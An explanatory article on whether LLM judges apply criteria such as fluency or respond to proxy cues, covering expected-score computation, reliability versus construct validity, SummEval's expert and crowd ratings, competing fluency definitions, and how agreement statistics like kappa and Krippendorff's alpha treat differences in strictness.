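# Do LLM judges understand criteria such as fluency, or do they score surface features?

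## What an LLM judge does, and what would count as understanding a criterion

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score or compare texts in place of a human rater. The user gives the model a criterion, which is a named quality with its definition, and the model returns a number or a preference. Common criteria include coherence, factual consistency and fluency, which is roughly how well formed and natural a text's sentences are. LLM judges became widely used from 2023 onwards because human rating is slow and expensive, and older automatic metrics, which mostly count the words a text shares with a reference text, correlate poorly with human opinion on open-ended tasks.

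A model may give plausible fluency scores without applying the criterion of fluency. It may instead be responding to length, correct spelling, tidy formatting or predictable wording, any of which can go along with fluency in a given set of texts. Agreement with human judgments does not rule this out. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, compared 11 models with human annotations on 20 data sets and found that agreement varied widely with the property being judged. They also warn that people and models may sometimes agree only because similar biases affect both.

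### How a judge arrives at a score

An LLM judge might be asked to score a news summary for fluency. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, introduced a prompt template that later studies still follow. It describes the task, defines the criterion, lists a few evaluation steps, presents the text, and ends with a form that has a blank after the criterion's name. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, added a rubric, a written description of each score level. Their fluency rubric reserves 5 for summaries with no grammatical errors, formatting problems or unnatural phrasing. A 3 allows noticeable errors in one or two sentences, and a 1 means most sentences are so broken that the summary is hard to understand. They prompt the model separately for each criterion, and they leave the source article out of the fluency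 prompt because a reader can judge the sentences without it.

The prompt stops exactly where the score should come next. At that position the model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word, a piece of a word, or a character such as a digit). The scoring procedure keeps the logits z₁ to z₅ of the five tokens "1" to "5", discards the rest, and converts the five into probabilities that add up to one:

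$$P(s) = \frac{e^{z_s}}{\sum_{k=1}^{5} e^{z_k}}$$

The score is the expectation of the digit under those probabilities:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{s=1}^{5} s \cdot P(s)$$

Suppose the five probabilities for one summary are 0, 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. Its score is 3 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.4 = 4.3. Another summary, with probabilities of 0, 0, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, scores 3.9. The most likely digit is 4 for both, so using only that digit would produce a tie. Liu and colleagues adopted the expected score to separate such cases, because models nearly always answer in whole numbers, even when the prompt asks for decimals, and on some tasks a single digit dominates the answers.

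Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, used both methods to predict which of two responses people preferred. The expectation was more accurate than the most likely answer in 92 of 120 comparisons. They found that this advantage shrinks when the judge writes out its reasoning before scoring, because the reasoning narrows the distribution. When GPT-4o scored single responses on one of their two data sets, the average standard deviation, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.103 without written reasoning and 0.039 with it.

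Studies apply the method differently, which affects what one can compare. GPT-4 did not expose its token probabilities in 2023, so Liu and colleagues sampled 20 answers and used the share of each digit, which measures probabilities only in steps of 0.05. Haldar and colleagues round the expectation to the nearest whole number before most of their comparisons with human ratings, so 4.3 and 3.9 tie again at 4. The method also works on longer scales. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) applies it to scores from 0 to 100, where a 60% probability of "30" and a 40% probability of "40" give a score of 34.

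This arithmetic includes no measure of fluency. A P(4) of 0.5 means that "4" has a 50% chance of coming next after this particular prompt, given that the next token is one of the five digits. Anything in the prompt that changes that chance will change the score. Discarding the other tokens can also hide problems. If the model puts 95% of its probability on a word that begins a refusal, the remaining 5% still yields an ordinary-looking score. Checking how much probability the five digits held before the conversion can reveal this.

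### Reliable scores and valid scores

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives similar results. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three open models three times each with identical prompts and settings, and measured how well each model agreed with itself. It used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When the models labelled summaries as factually consistent or inconsistent with an article, their alphas were 0.33, 0.63 and 0.79. When they rated summaries from 1 to 5, self-agreement depended heavily on the criterion, and it was very low for all three models on fluency.

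Most of this noise comes from sampling a written answer. Always taking the most likely answer, or computing the expected score directly from the logits, removes that part. The same prompt then gives the same score, apart from small numerical differences between machines. But repeatable scores are not necessarily more accurate. When Haldar and Hockenmaier switched sampling off in the consistency task, accuracy against the human labels was 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points lower than the average for a single sampled run.

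Construct validity is how well a score measures the quality its users take it to measure. In psychology, a construct is a quality, such as anxiety or fluency, that nobody can observe directly, so a test must measure it through something observable. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) gives the example of a thermometer welded to one reading, which is perfectly stable and measures nothing. The paper also follows the modern view that validity belongs to an interpretation of scores and not to the instrument alone. The same scores can therefore be a valid measure of spelling and an invalid measure of fluency.

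A stronger model does not necessarily fix an invalid measurement. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study that set out to count hallucinations, meaning falsehoods that an agent asserts, among cooperating AI agents. The judge's task was to flag any statement incompatible with the facts, so it also flagged agents that were only reporting a teammate's mistake. Three capable judges reproduced the error when the researchers scored their labels in the same way. The mismatch also varied with the experimental condition, so it biased the study's comparison instead of just adding noise.

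High reliability figures can hide such problems. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which covers 21 models and 541,000 judgments, found that high agreement between repeated runs often masked severe position bias, a tendency to favour a text because of its place in the prompt. Some reliability statistics hardly describe the judge. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark 180 short science answers against ten-point checklists and computed KR-20, a standard measure of how consistently a test's items rank the people or texts being tested. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's marks and 0.5231 for the error-free answer key. A perfect judge would therefore have scored almost the same, so a coefficient of 0.52 is not evidence of a mediocre judge. In Zhu's simulations, changing only the spread of quality among the answers moved the coefficient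 from 0.01 to 0.68 while the judge's error rate stayed at 4.72%.

### Four questions in place of one

There is no agreed test for whether a judge understands fluency, but tests exist for the following questions, which together cover most of what a user of the scores needs to know.

1. Do the scores order texts as competent raters do?
2. Do they hold still when only irrelevant features of the text change?
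3. Do they move when the quality itself changes?
4. Do they depend on which criterion the prompt asked for?

Most published evaluations of judges measure only agreement with raters. Agreement here means ranking texts in the same order, not giving them the exact same scores, since a judge that is one point stricter than people on every text may still be applying their criterion. The raters must also be competent, because agreement with careless raters is poor evidence that a judge understands the criterion.

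Chen and colleagues define a valid judge as one that has both invariance to irrelevant changes and sensitivity to relevant ones, and they prove that success at one places no limit on failure at the other. For example, a judge that gives every text a 4 ignores all irrelevant changes, but it also ignores the relevant ones. Whether a change is relevant depends on the criterion, not on the size of the edit. Putting a whole summary into lower case doesn't affect its coherence, but it does harm its fluency under a definition that lists capitalisation errors. Deleting a single verb can ruin a sentence, while a good paraphrase of a whole paragraph leaves its fluency unchanged.

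Chen and colleagues keep the criterion fixed in all their tests, so they can't rule out a judge that scores overall quality whatever criterion the prompt names. Such a judge would rank texts fairly well on any criterion, since good texts tend to be good in several ways at once, and its scores would drop when an edit made a text worse. To detect it, one has to score the same text on different criteria. An accurate summary in broken sentences, for example, should get a low score for fluency and a high one for factual consistency.

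A judge can agree with human ratings without assessing the criterion they measure. Suppose a judge ignores its prompt and counts spelling errors, starting at 5 and taking off a point for each error, down to a minimum of 1. Its user tries it on a few hundred short essays by language learners, in which the writers who misspell most also write the most broken sentences. Experienced teachers have rated the same essays for fluency, defined as grammar and natural phrasing, with spelling scored separately. The judge ranks the essays much as the teachers do, and it gives each essay the same score every time.

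The user then tries single sentences. "The committee received the report on Tuesday and published it the next day" gets a 5. Misspelling two words as "recieved" and "publised" lowers the score to 3, though this is irrelevant to how well formed the sentence is. "Report the on committee Tuesday received the and it next published day the" has no misspelt words and gets a 5, although it is no longer fluent. All the scores stay the same when the user asks for coherence or factual consistency instead. In this collection of essays, spelling was a proxy cue, a surface feature that goes along with the criterion but isn't part of it. If the next batch of essays has been through a spelling checker, the scores will no longer agree with the teachers'.

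If the teachers' definition had included spelling, the drop from 5 to 3 would have been at least partly correct. None of the four questions can be answered until the definition is settled.

A judge that does well on all four uses the criterion much as people do, at least on the kinds of text and edit that the tests covered. This does not settle whether the model understands fluency in a deeper sense, such as having a concept of it or grasping why readers care, because two systems can give the same scores for different reasons. A model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, can provide evidence of what information is present and how the model uses it, but philosophers can still disagree about whether that amounts to understanding. People can decide whether to trust the scores without resolving that disagreement.

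### SummEval

Much of the evidence on fluency judges comes from one data set. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, took 100 articles at random from a standard collection of CNN and Daily Mail news stories and gathered summaries of each from 16 automatic systems, 1,600 summaries in all. The systems date from 2017 to 2019, before current language models, and their output contains more surface errors than a present-day model would make. Three experts and five crowd workers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

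| Criterion | What the raters had to judge |
|---|---|
| Coherence | whether the sentences together form an organised whole |
| Consistency | whether the source article supports every statement |
| Fluency | the quality of the individual sentences, including grammar, formatting and capitalisation |
| Relevance | whether the summary selects the important content and leaves out the rest |

The experts had each written about summarisation, two in conference papers and one in an undergraduate thesis. Their first round of ratings agreed poorly, with an alpha of 0.41, below the crowd workers' 0.49. In a second round they reviewed large disagreements, and alpha rose to 0.71. They could see one another's earlier scores while doing so, which Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge may have pulled ratings towards the average. The 0.71 therefore overstates how well three experts would agree working independently.

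The crowd workers barely separated the criteria. One summary in the set is accurate but repeats itself, including the phrase "caught on camera camera camera". The experts gave it an average of 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency, while the crowd workers gave it 3.2 and 2.8. Across the data set, the correlation between the two groups' average scores was close to zero, so a judge's scores cannot closely follow both groups' ratings.

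## Deciding what human raters mean by fluency

Groups of raters can disagree widely, as SummEval's experts and crowd workers did, so an evaluator has to decide which raters to compare an LLM judge with and find out what those raters took fluency to mean.

This difficulty is older than LLM judges. *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) examined how researchers who build text-generating systems had reported their human evaluations. It counted more than 200 terms for the qualities that raters had scored, and called the state of human evaluation "extremely confused". *Disentangling the Properties of Human Evaluation Methods* (Belz, Mille and Howcroft, 2020) added that readers generally could not tell which evaluations should give similar results on the same texts. The confusion also affects automatic metrics, because researchers check them against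 human ratings.

Belz and colleagues proposed sorting criteria by a few basic properties, which Ehud Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of Aberdeen, summarises in lecture slides. One property is whether a criterion concerns a text's form, its content or both. Another is whether raters judge the text on its own, against its input, or by its use in an outside task. Fluency in SummEval concerns form, and raters can judge it from the text alone, whereas factual consistency concerns content and requires the source article. Sorting criteria this way prevents some confusions, but two evaluations can both treat fluency as a matter of form and still deduct points for different faults.

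### Definitions in use

SummEval's full definition of fluency, which Haldar and colleagues copied into their judges' prompt, concerns individual sentences and asks for "no formatting problems, capitalization errors or obviously ungrammatical sentences" (fragments, for example) "that make the text difficult to read". It is unclear whether the last clause applies to the whole list or only to ungrammatical sentences, so raters could count only the missing capitals that make the text difficult to read, or all of them. Either way, the definition is a list of faults, and a summary made of short, plain, correct sentences can get a 5.

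*DETECT* (Korobeynikova, Battisti and colleagues, 2025) covers German text simplification, which means rewriting difficult sentences for readers who need easier ones. It defines fluency as grammatical correctness plus natural flow. This is more demanding than SummEval's list, because a sentence can follow every rule and still sound odd. *DETECT* scores vocabulary under a separate criterion, simplicity, which rewards common words and simple sentence structures.

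Microsoft treats vocabulary in nearly the opposite way in *FluencyEvaluator.cs*, the source code of a ready-made LLM judge in its .NET library. The judge's prompt defines fluency to include grammatical accuracy, vocabulary range, sentence complexity, coherence and readability. It requires sophisticated vocabulary and complex, varied sentences for a 5. One example of a 3 is "I'm planning to visit friends and maybe see a movie together", which has no errors, while one example of a 5 begins "Globalization exerts a profound influence on cultural diversity". Under SummEval's definition, both sentences deserve a 5. A good plain-language simplification would struggle to score above 3 on Microsoft's scale because it is simple.

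The ten examples in that prompt also differ in length, and someone who knew no English could sort them by level almost perfectly by counting words. The examples for levels 1 and 2 have 6 to 9 words, those for level 3 have 11, those for level 4 have 19 and 21, and those for level 5 have 25 and 30. Their subjects change as well, from pizza and soccer to conservation and globalisation.

The comments at the top of the file describe the score more narrowly. They define fluency as linguistic correctness, which covers grammar, syntax and appropriate vocabulary. GitHub (2025), which Microsoft owns, announced a fluency score in almost the same terms and put text that "reads naturally, flows smoothly" under coherence. Microsoft's documentation for its hosted evaluator uses the broad list, which includes how smoothly a text conveys ideas. The default pass mark there is 3, so plain, correct sentences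 should get the minimum passing score.

Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) use a still broader definition in *Lost in Translation*, a study of how the quality of a user's English affects language models' answers. They treat fluency as a composite of five scores from a rubric for essays by learners of English: content, organisation, vocabulary, language use and mechanics. Content covers relevance and the development of ideas, so writing that strays off topic can score lower for fluency.

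Each of these definitions of fluency is reasonable for some purpose. A language teacher wants to know how much English a student can use, and a page of plain, correct sentences isn't enough to tell. An editor checking news summaries mostly wants no mistakes. A mismatch arises when someone tests a judge designed for the teacher's purpose against ratings collected for the editor's.

### Experts and crowd workers on the same summaries

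Raters can apply the same written definition differently. For each SummEval summary, Haldar and colleagues took the median of the three expert scores and the median of the five crowd scores, and measured how well the two medians agreed. Krippendorff's alpha was −0.39 for fluency, which is worse than chance. It was −0.35 for consistency, 0.02 for coherence and 0.06 for relevance.

A negative alpha is easy to misread. The coefficient is

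$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where D_o is the average disagreement between scores for the same text, and D_e is the average disagreement between two scores drawn at random from the whole pool. Suppose the experts give each of 100 summaries a 5 and the crowd gives each of them a 4. The two groups then disagree on every summary. Two random draws from a pool of a hundred 5s and a hundred 4s differ only about half the time. D_o is therefore about twice D_e, and alpha is about −1. Yet the groups have not ranked any two summaries in opposite orders. One is simply a point stricter than the other.

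In SummEval, similarly, the experts' median fluency score was 5 for 86% of the summaries, while the crowd's most common score was 4 on every criterion, including fluency. Alpha was negative on fluency and consistency, the two criteria on which the experts gave the highest marks. A difference in strictness cannot be the whole explanation, because a constant gap of one point would not change the correlation between the two groups' scores, and the correlation between their average scores was close to zero.

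Haldar and colleagues measured how far each group separated the four criteria by computing alpha between pairs of criteria in that group's scores, treating the two criteria as if they were two raters. For the crowd, alpha was between 0.36 and 0.57 for all six pairs. The experts' fluency scores partly agreed with their consistency scores (0.43), as did their coherence scores with their relevance scores (0.52), but alpha was slightly negative for the other four pairs.

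The crowd workers may have paid little attention to the definitions, or they may have understood fluency in the everyday sense of a text that reads well. They are unlikely to have clicked at random, because the five workers agreed moderately well. Their ratings could be a usable record of whether ordinary readers liked a summary, but they are a poor standard for judging fluency separately from the other three qualities.

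The experts are a better standard, though they did not apply the definition literally either. The definition counts capitalisation errors against fluency, and Haldar and colleagues describe SummEval's summaries as uniformly lower-case. If the experts had deducted a point for missing capitals, hardly any summary could have earned a 5. They evidently ignored the lower case, perhaps because every summary had it or because it did not make the text hard to read. Haldar and colleagues suggest that their own rubric, which allows no formatting problems in a 5, may have contributed to their judges' poor agreement with the experts on fluency. A judge can therefore agree less with the raters because it follows the written definition more closely than they did.

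Individual experts disagreed too. One summary of a football story ends with a scrap of website text, "click here for all the latest arsenal news news". The three experts scored the summary 4, 2 and 3 for fluency. Readers might disagree about whether the scrap is a formatting problem or irrelevant content, which SummEval scores under relevance.

### Correct grammar and correct Bashkir

Several definitions of fluency combine grammar with natural phrasing, and an LLM judge may agree with human raters on one but not the other. Arabov and Khaybullina (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language*, report evidence of this from Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia with little text online. They adapted six language models to Bashkir, and three native speakers rated 100 of the generated texts from 1 to 5 on grammar, coherence and correctness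 of the language. The speakers agreed well, with alphas of 0.77, 0.69 and 0.77. Three open LLM judges scored the texts on the same criteria, and Arabov and Khaybullina averaged the judges' scores.

The rank correlation between the judges and the speakers was 0.462 for grammar, 0.334 for coherence and 0.162 for correctness of the language. The last figure was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). With 100 texts, its rough 95% interval is −0.04 to 0.35, so there may be a weak relationship that the sample was too small to establish.

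The average scores also suggest that the judges assessed correctness badly. The speakers gave texts from YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B, the strongest of the six models, an average of 3.82, and texts from the much smaller GPT-2 base 2.33. The judges reversed the order, giving them 2.56 and 2.66 respectively. Across the six models, the judges' averages spanned half a point, while the speakers' spanned more than two points.

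These numbers do not identify the faults that the speakers heard, but a likely kind is phrasing that is grammatical but unidiomatic. In English, "She made a photo of the strong rain" has correct agreement, tense and word order, but a native speaker notices that people *take* photos and that rain is *heavy*. Speakers learn this from long exposure to what people usually say, not from general rules of grammar. In Bashkir, similar faults might be word-for-word translations from Russian or forms that belong to Tatar, a close relative. A judge with little Bashkir in its training data might check word endings fairly well but miss these faults. Foreign words may also have played a part, since by the study's own measure about 40% of the tokens that the three larger models generated were not Bashkir.

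The judges' more detailed scores are consistent with this explanation. Arabov and Khaybullina also had the judges rate morphology (the forms of words), vocabulary and syntax separately. The judges' morphology scores correlated with their grammar scores at 0.60. Their vocabulary scores correlated with their scores for correctness of the language at only 0.22, so word choice, as the judges assessed it, explains little of the correctness scores.

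All three judges were small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and a larger model might do better. Even then, an evaluator who collects only a single fluency score could not tell which parts of fluency the judge misses, because a judge that agrees with native speakers only on grammar can still correlate fairly well with their overall fluency ratings.

### Constitutive features and proxy cues

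Unlike proxy cues, some surface features are constitutive, meaning they are part of the definition of fluency. An agreement error such as "the results shows" makes a sentence less fluent under every definition above, so a judge should lower the sentence's score.

An evaluator needs this distinction to interpret a correlation between a feature and a judge's scores. Under SummEval's definition, fluency scores should fall as agreement errors become more frequent. Scores that rise with length are suspicious, although the longer texts in a collection may happen to contain fewer errors.

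Some features are constitutive under one definition and proxy cues under another. The table compares SummEval's definition with the prompt in Microsoft's source code.

| Feature of the text | SummEval | Microsoft's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement error | Constitutive | Constitutive |
| Misspelt word | Not listed | Not listed |
| Lower case throughout | Constitutive as written, though the experts mostly ignored it | Not listed |
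| A correct sentence that appears twice | Outside fluency; relevance covers redundancy | Constitutive; repetition is typical of level 2 |
| Rare or sophisticated words | Proxy cue | Constitutive; level 5 requires sophisticated vocabulary |
| Many subordinate clauses | Proxy cue | Constitutive; level 5 requires complex sentences |
| Number of words in the text | Proxy cue | Proxy cue, though the examples get longer at higher levels |
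| Headings and bullet points | Proxy cue, unless the formatting is faulty | Proxy cue |

Suppose changing "use" to "utilise" throughout a text raises a judge's fluency score. This is a bias under SummEval's definition of fluency, but it may be the right response under Microsoft's if "utilise" counts as sophisticated vocabulary.

Surprisingly, neither definition covers spelling. Most raters would probably deduct points for a misspelt word, and the learners' rubric that Zhou and colleagues use lists spelling under mechanics. When a definition omits spelling, each rater has to decide alone whether it counts, so a drop in the judge's score after a spelling error is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

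A single row can't cover repetition, because repeated words and repeated sentences can affect fluency differently. The phrase "caught on camera camera camera" is ungrammatical, so it lowers fluency even under SummEval's definition. Repeating a whole well-formed sentence doesn't lower fluency under that definition, because it considers only the quality of individual sentences.

A judge that relies on a feature in the definition of fluency can still be invalid. For example, a judge that counted only agreement errors would overlook fragments, missing words and everything else the definition lists.

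A rubric can also make length part of the criterion by accident. Haldar and colleagues' rubric allows at most one minor grammatical issue for a 4. A five-sentence summary with one such issue can still get a 4, but a ten-sentence summary with the same error rate has two issues and scores lower. A judge that applied this rubric perfectly would therefore tend to give longer summaries lower scores. To avoid this, an evaluator would have to score the share of faulty sentences instead of their number.

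### What to write down before anyone rates

The definition should say whether raters are judging each sentence or the whole passage. While Korobeynikova and colleagues were developing their judge's prompt, they tried GPT-4o on a simplification that split one sentence about household finances into two. GPT-4o found no errors or awkward phrasing and gave it 90 out of 100 for fluency. A human expert suggested about 70 because the first sentence did not lead smoothly into the second. The expert's score is the better one if raters judge the whole passage, but GPT-4o's is better if they judge each sentence separately. In the later evaluation, three native German-speaking experts agreed much less on fluency (alpha 0.38) than on whether the simplification kept the meaning (0.78). Uncertainty about the unit of text may have contributed. The lack of variation in scores may have too, since more than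 half of the simplifications got the top fluency score.

The next step is to list the errors that count. The list should specify whether doubtful cases count, such as spelling, capitalisation, repeated sentences, and phrases that are grammatical but that no native speaker would use. It should also specify whether an error always counts or only when it hinders reading, and whether raters can raise a score for good style or only lower it for faults.

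The reference population is the group whose usage sets the standard. "We had to prepone the meeting" is ordinary English in India but puzzling in Britain. For Bashkir, the population was native speakers. For simplified German, it might be the readers who need the simplification, and their sense of what reads smoothly may differ from an expert's.

Raters can belong to that population or only be familiar with its usage. The evaluator should record who they are, how many there are, what training they had, whether they saw one another's scores, and whether the final score is a mean or a median. Careful raters can still apply unwritten norms, as happens with learner essays. The judge's prompt should contain the same definition the raters received, although only a test can show whether the wording affects the judge's scores.

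A study of news summaries might define fluency as the share of sentences that an adult reader of British newspapers would accept without correction. Agreement errors, misspellings, missing words and unidiomatic phrases would count against a sentence, but capitalisation, spacing and repetition of whole sentences would not. Three copy editors would score every summary independently, and the median would be the reference score. On a first batch of perhaps twenty summaries, the editors should also underline the fault behind each deduction. If SummEval's experts had done this, they would have left the lower-case names unmarked, showing that they were not counting capitalisation.

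## Comparing the judge's scores with human ratings

An evaluator who has human ratings and knows which definition the raters applied can have the judge score the same texts, then measure how well the two sets of scores agree. There are several statistics for measuring agreement, and the same judge can appear perfect on one and worse than chance on another.

### What each statistic punishes

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the ranking of the texts by the judge's scores matches their ranking by the experts' scores. It ranges from −1 to 1 and depends only on the order of the texts, so a judge that scores every text two points below the experts still has a correlation of 1 with them.

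Quadratic-weighted kappa punishes differences in strictness as well. It compares the average squared gap between the judge's and the human's score for the same text with the average squared gap when texts are paired at random. For judge scores x and human scores y, this works out as

$$\kappa_w = \frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(x,y)}{\mathrm{var}(x)+\mathrm{var}(y)+(\bar{x}-\bar{y})^2}$$

The covariance in the numerator is large when the two sets of scores rise and fall together. The last term in the denominator is the squared difference between the two averages, so a judge that scores more harshly than the human raters gets a lower kappa even if it ranks every item in the same order as they do.

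The interval form of Krippendorff's alpha also uses squared gaps, but a harsh judge lowers alpha more than it lowers kappa. Kappa's random pairs always match a human score with a judge score, so the judge's harshness widens those gaps too. Alpha draws both scores from a single pool, so nearly half of its random pairs come from the same rater, and harshness does not change the gaps in those pairs.

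Suppose experts rate ten summaries for fluency and give nine of them a 5 and one a 3. A judge gives the same nine a 3 and the remaining one a 1. The order is exactly the experts' order, so the rank correlation is 1. But every score is two points lower, so the average squared gap for the same text is 4. The pool of twenty scores contains nine 5s, ten 3s and one 1, and the average squared gap over its 190 possible pairs is 544/190, or 2.86. Alpha is therefore

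$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{4}{2.86} \approx -0.40$$

The table compares this harsh judge with two others that score the same ten summaries.

| Judge's scores | Exact matches | Rank correlation | Weighted kappa | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 for the nine good summaries, 1 for the faulty one | 0% | 1.00 | 0.15 | −0.40 |
| 5 for everything | 90% | undefined | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 for nine summaries including the faulty one, 3 for a good one | 80% | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.06 |

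The judge that always answers 5 has the most exact matches with the human ratings, though it doesn't need to read the summaries. Haldar and Hockenmaier prefer alpha to plain accuracy because accuracy doesn't correct for chance agreement. *Reliability without Validity* calls the difference between the exact-match rate and kappa "kappa deflation", and for the judge that always answers 5 this difference is 0.90.

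Correcting for chance can understate agreement. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that kappa and alpha may be low when one label dominates, even if the raters usually match, so it also reports raw agreement.

All these figures depend on which texts are in the sample. If the experts had given five of the ten summaries a 3, and the judge had still scored every summary exactly two points lower than they did, its alpha would have been 0.05 and its kappa 0.33. In the original sample, the rank correlation depends entirely on one faulty summary. The experts' fluency ratings in SummEval are also mostly 5s. Haldar and colleagues obtained negative alphas for two open judges on those ratings, but these alphas do not by themselves show that the judges ranked the summaries badly.

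A judge's agreement coefficient should also be compared with the reliability of human reviewers. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German, reports how reliable a single human reviewer is and treats that as the ceiling for the judge. It also reports the average size of the judge's errors, because a judge that is consistently too strict can still correlate highly with human ratings. For pass/fail decisions, it reports a separate kappa.

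Rank correlations on SummEval are moderate. Bavaresco and colleagues report correlations of 0.19 to 0.54, averaged over the four criteria, for the six models that nearly always gave a valid answer. Across their data sets with graded ratings, every model's scores correlated better with non-experts' ratings than with experts'. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely on surface features that language models are also sensitive to, but they call this speculative. Experts and non-experts mostly rated different material, which could also explain the difference.

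### Judges with the same correlation and different standards

Large differences in strictness are common. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, registered the hypotheses and analyses of an audit before collecting any data. Twelve LLM judges scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on five criteria whose scores add up to a total out of 1,000. Eleven of the judges also scored 1,400 English essays.

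On the Portuguese essays, all twelve judges' totals had a Pearson correlation of between 0.47 and 0.56 with the human totals. Pearson correlation ignores a constant difference in strictness, however, and the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores while the harshest averaged 189 points below. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both had a correlation of 0.53, but Llama averaged 40 points below the human scores and Claude 189 points below. Their weighted kappas were 0.38 and 0.25, respectively. On the English essays, the two trained human raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages spread over 15% to 33% of it.

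A user can correct for a judge's strictness with a small set of human-scored texts. Estimating each judge's average difference from the human scores on 100 essays, then subtracting it, lowered the typical error on other essays from 191 points to 160. The remaining error was large, so strictness was only part of the disagreement.

Item response theory, a method that test designers use to study exam questions, can separate strictness from the ability to tell texts apart. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, model the probability that a judge gives a text at least score k as

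$$P(Y \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b_k)}}$$

Here θ is the text's quality, and the threshold b_k is the quality at which the judge has a 50% chance of giving a score of k or more. A harsh judge has high thresholds. The slope a measures how strongly the scores depend on quality, so a judge with a slope near zero gives good and bad texts similar scores.

However, the method does not show what θ represents. Choi and colleagues estimate θ from a judge's own scores under slightly different prompts, so a judge that consistently counted spelling errors would appear to measure "quality" very precisely. They therefore add a second step, in which they compare these estimates with estimates from human ratings.

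### Learner essays and unwritten standards

Judges and raters can differ in strictness even when they use the same level descriptions. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, grouped 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, drawn from seven public data sets with human judgments, into nine panels. Three LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) scored every pair, as did two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. All five models were given the same criterion texts, without examples.

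One panel used 258 essays from ELLIPSE, a collection of writing by English learners in grades 8 to 12. Two trained raters had scored each essay from 1 to 5 on cohesion, syntax, vocabulary, phraseology, grammar and conventions. Agreement was measured by average weighted kappa.

| Who is compared | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Jev and the three LLM judges with one another | 0.38 |
| The same four judges with the human labels | 0.18 |
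| One human rater with the other | 0.50 |

The judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels on all seven panels that used graded scales. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports a similar result for analyses of European Court of Human Rights cases. Agreement among its three judges (alpha = 0.41) was well above agreement among the human annotators, but the best judge's rank correlation with the average human score was only 0.33. Adding more LLM judges is therefore a weak check on any one of them, since they may share the same mistake.

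On ELLIPSE, the judges all scored more harshly than the human raters, with averages 0.77 to 1.28 levels below the human labels. Each label was the average of two ratings, and rounding halves up accounts for 0.23 of a level. Jev matched the label exactly on 13.4% of pairs. When Rao and Callison-Burch added one level to all of Jev's scores, it matched on 50.4%, close to the 51.4% on which the two human raters matched each other. Jev also ranked the essays about as well as a single rater did, with a rank correlation of 0.48. But its weighted kappa rose only from 0.15 to 0.34 after the shift, so a constant difference doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

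The gap was widest on grammar. Depending on the judge, scores matched the label on 0.4% to 19.0% of essays, compared with 50.4% for the human raters. The rubric distinguishes the levels almost entirely by words for the quantity of errors: "throughout" at level 1, "many" at level 2, "some" at level 3, "minimal" at level 4 and "few or no" at level 5. Both raters gave one essay a 2, and all five judges gave it a 1. (The five include Jev twice, because it answered in two formats, and exclude the Decider.) Gemini's explanation was that virtually every clause contained errors, which is a fair reading of "throughout".

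Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters were following an unwritten standard. Training had taught them how many errors are usual in essays by learners of that age, so they took "many" to mean many for such a writer. The judges had only the wording and a note that level 5 means native-like facility, and they may have compared the essays with native writing. If so, they were assessing grammar, but relative to native writers instead of learners of that age.

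Another pair of panels is consistent with this explanation. Both contain conversational replies and use the same wording to define how engaging a reply is. On the panel where 59.4% of human ratings were at the top level, the judges scored 0.73 to 1.03 levels below the labels. On the other, where only 34.7% were at the top level, the judges were at most 0.31 levels below. The raters seem to have judged each reply against others in its collection. But the same pattern would appear if the judges generally avoided top scores. Rao and Callison-Burch formed their explanation after inspecting the errors and did not test whether example essays would close the gap.

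The Decider is an exception. It read the same descriptions, also without examples, and in one of its answer formats it matched the ELLIPSE labels on 51.0% of pairs, almost as often as a human rater did. A model that sees only the rubric can therefore come close to human-level agreement with the raters' scores, despite the raters' unwritten standards.

The Decider also agreed more closely with human ratings in HelpSteer2, a collection of scored chatbot replies that supplied another of the panels. On the correctness criterion, its weighted kappa was 0.49, while the LLM judges' were between 0.18 and 0.30. The Decider did better here because it had learned from the same rating scheme. It is a fine-tuned version of the open model Qwen3.8-27B, and its 626,033 training examples include human ratings from HelpSteer2. The comparison therefore did not test whether it could apply an unfamiliar criterion.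 No listed training source names ELLIPSE or its essays, and the ELLIPSE result remains unexplained. Training on many human ratings may have taught the model how raters generally score texts, but nobody has tested this.

### Separate criteria or one overall impression

An LLM judge can agree fairly well with human ratings of fluency even if its scores reflect only an overall impression of each text. To detect this, an evaluator has to compare the judge's scores across criteria.

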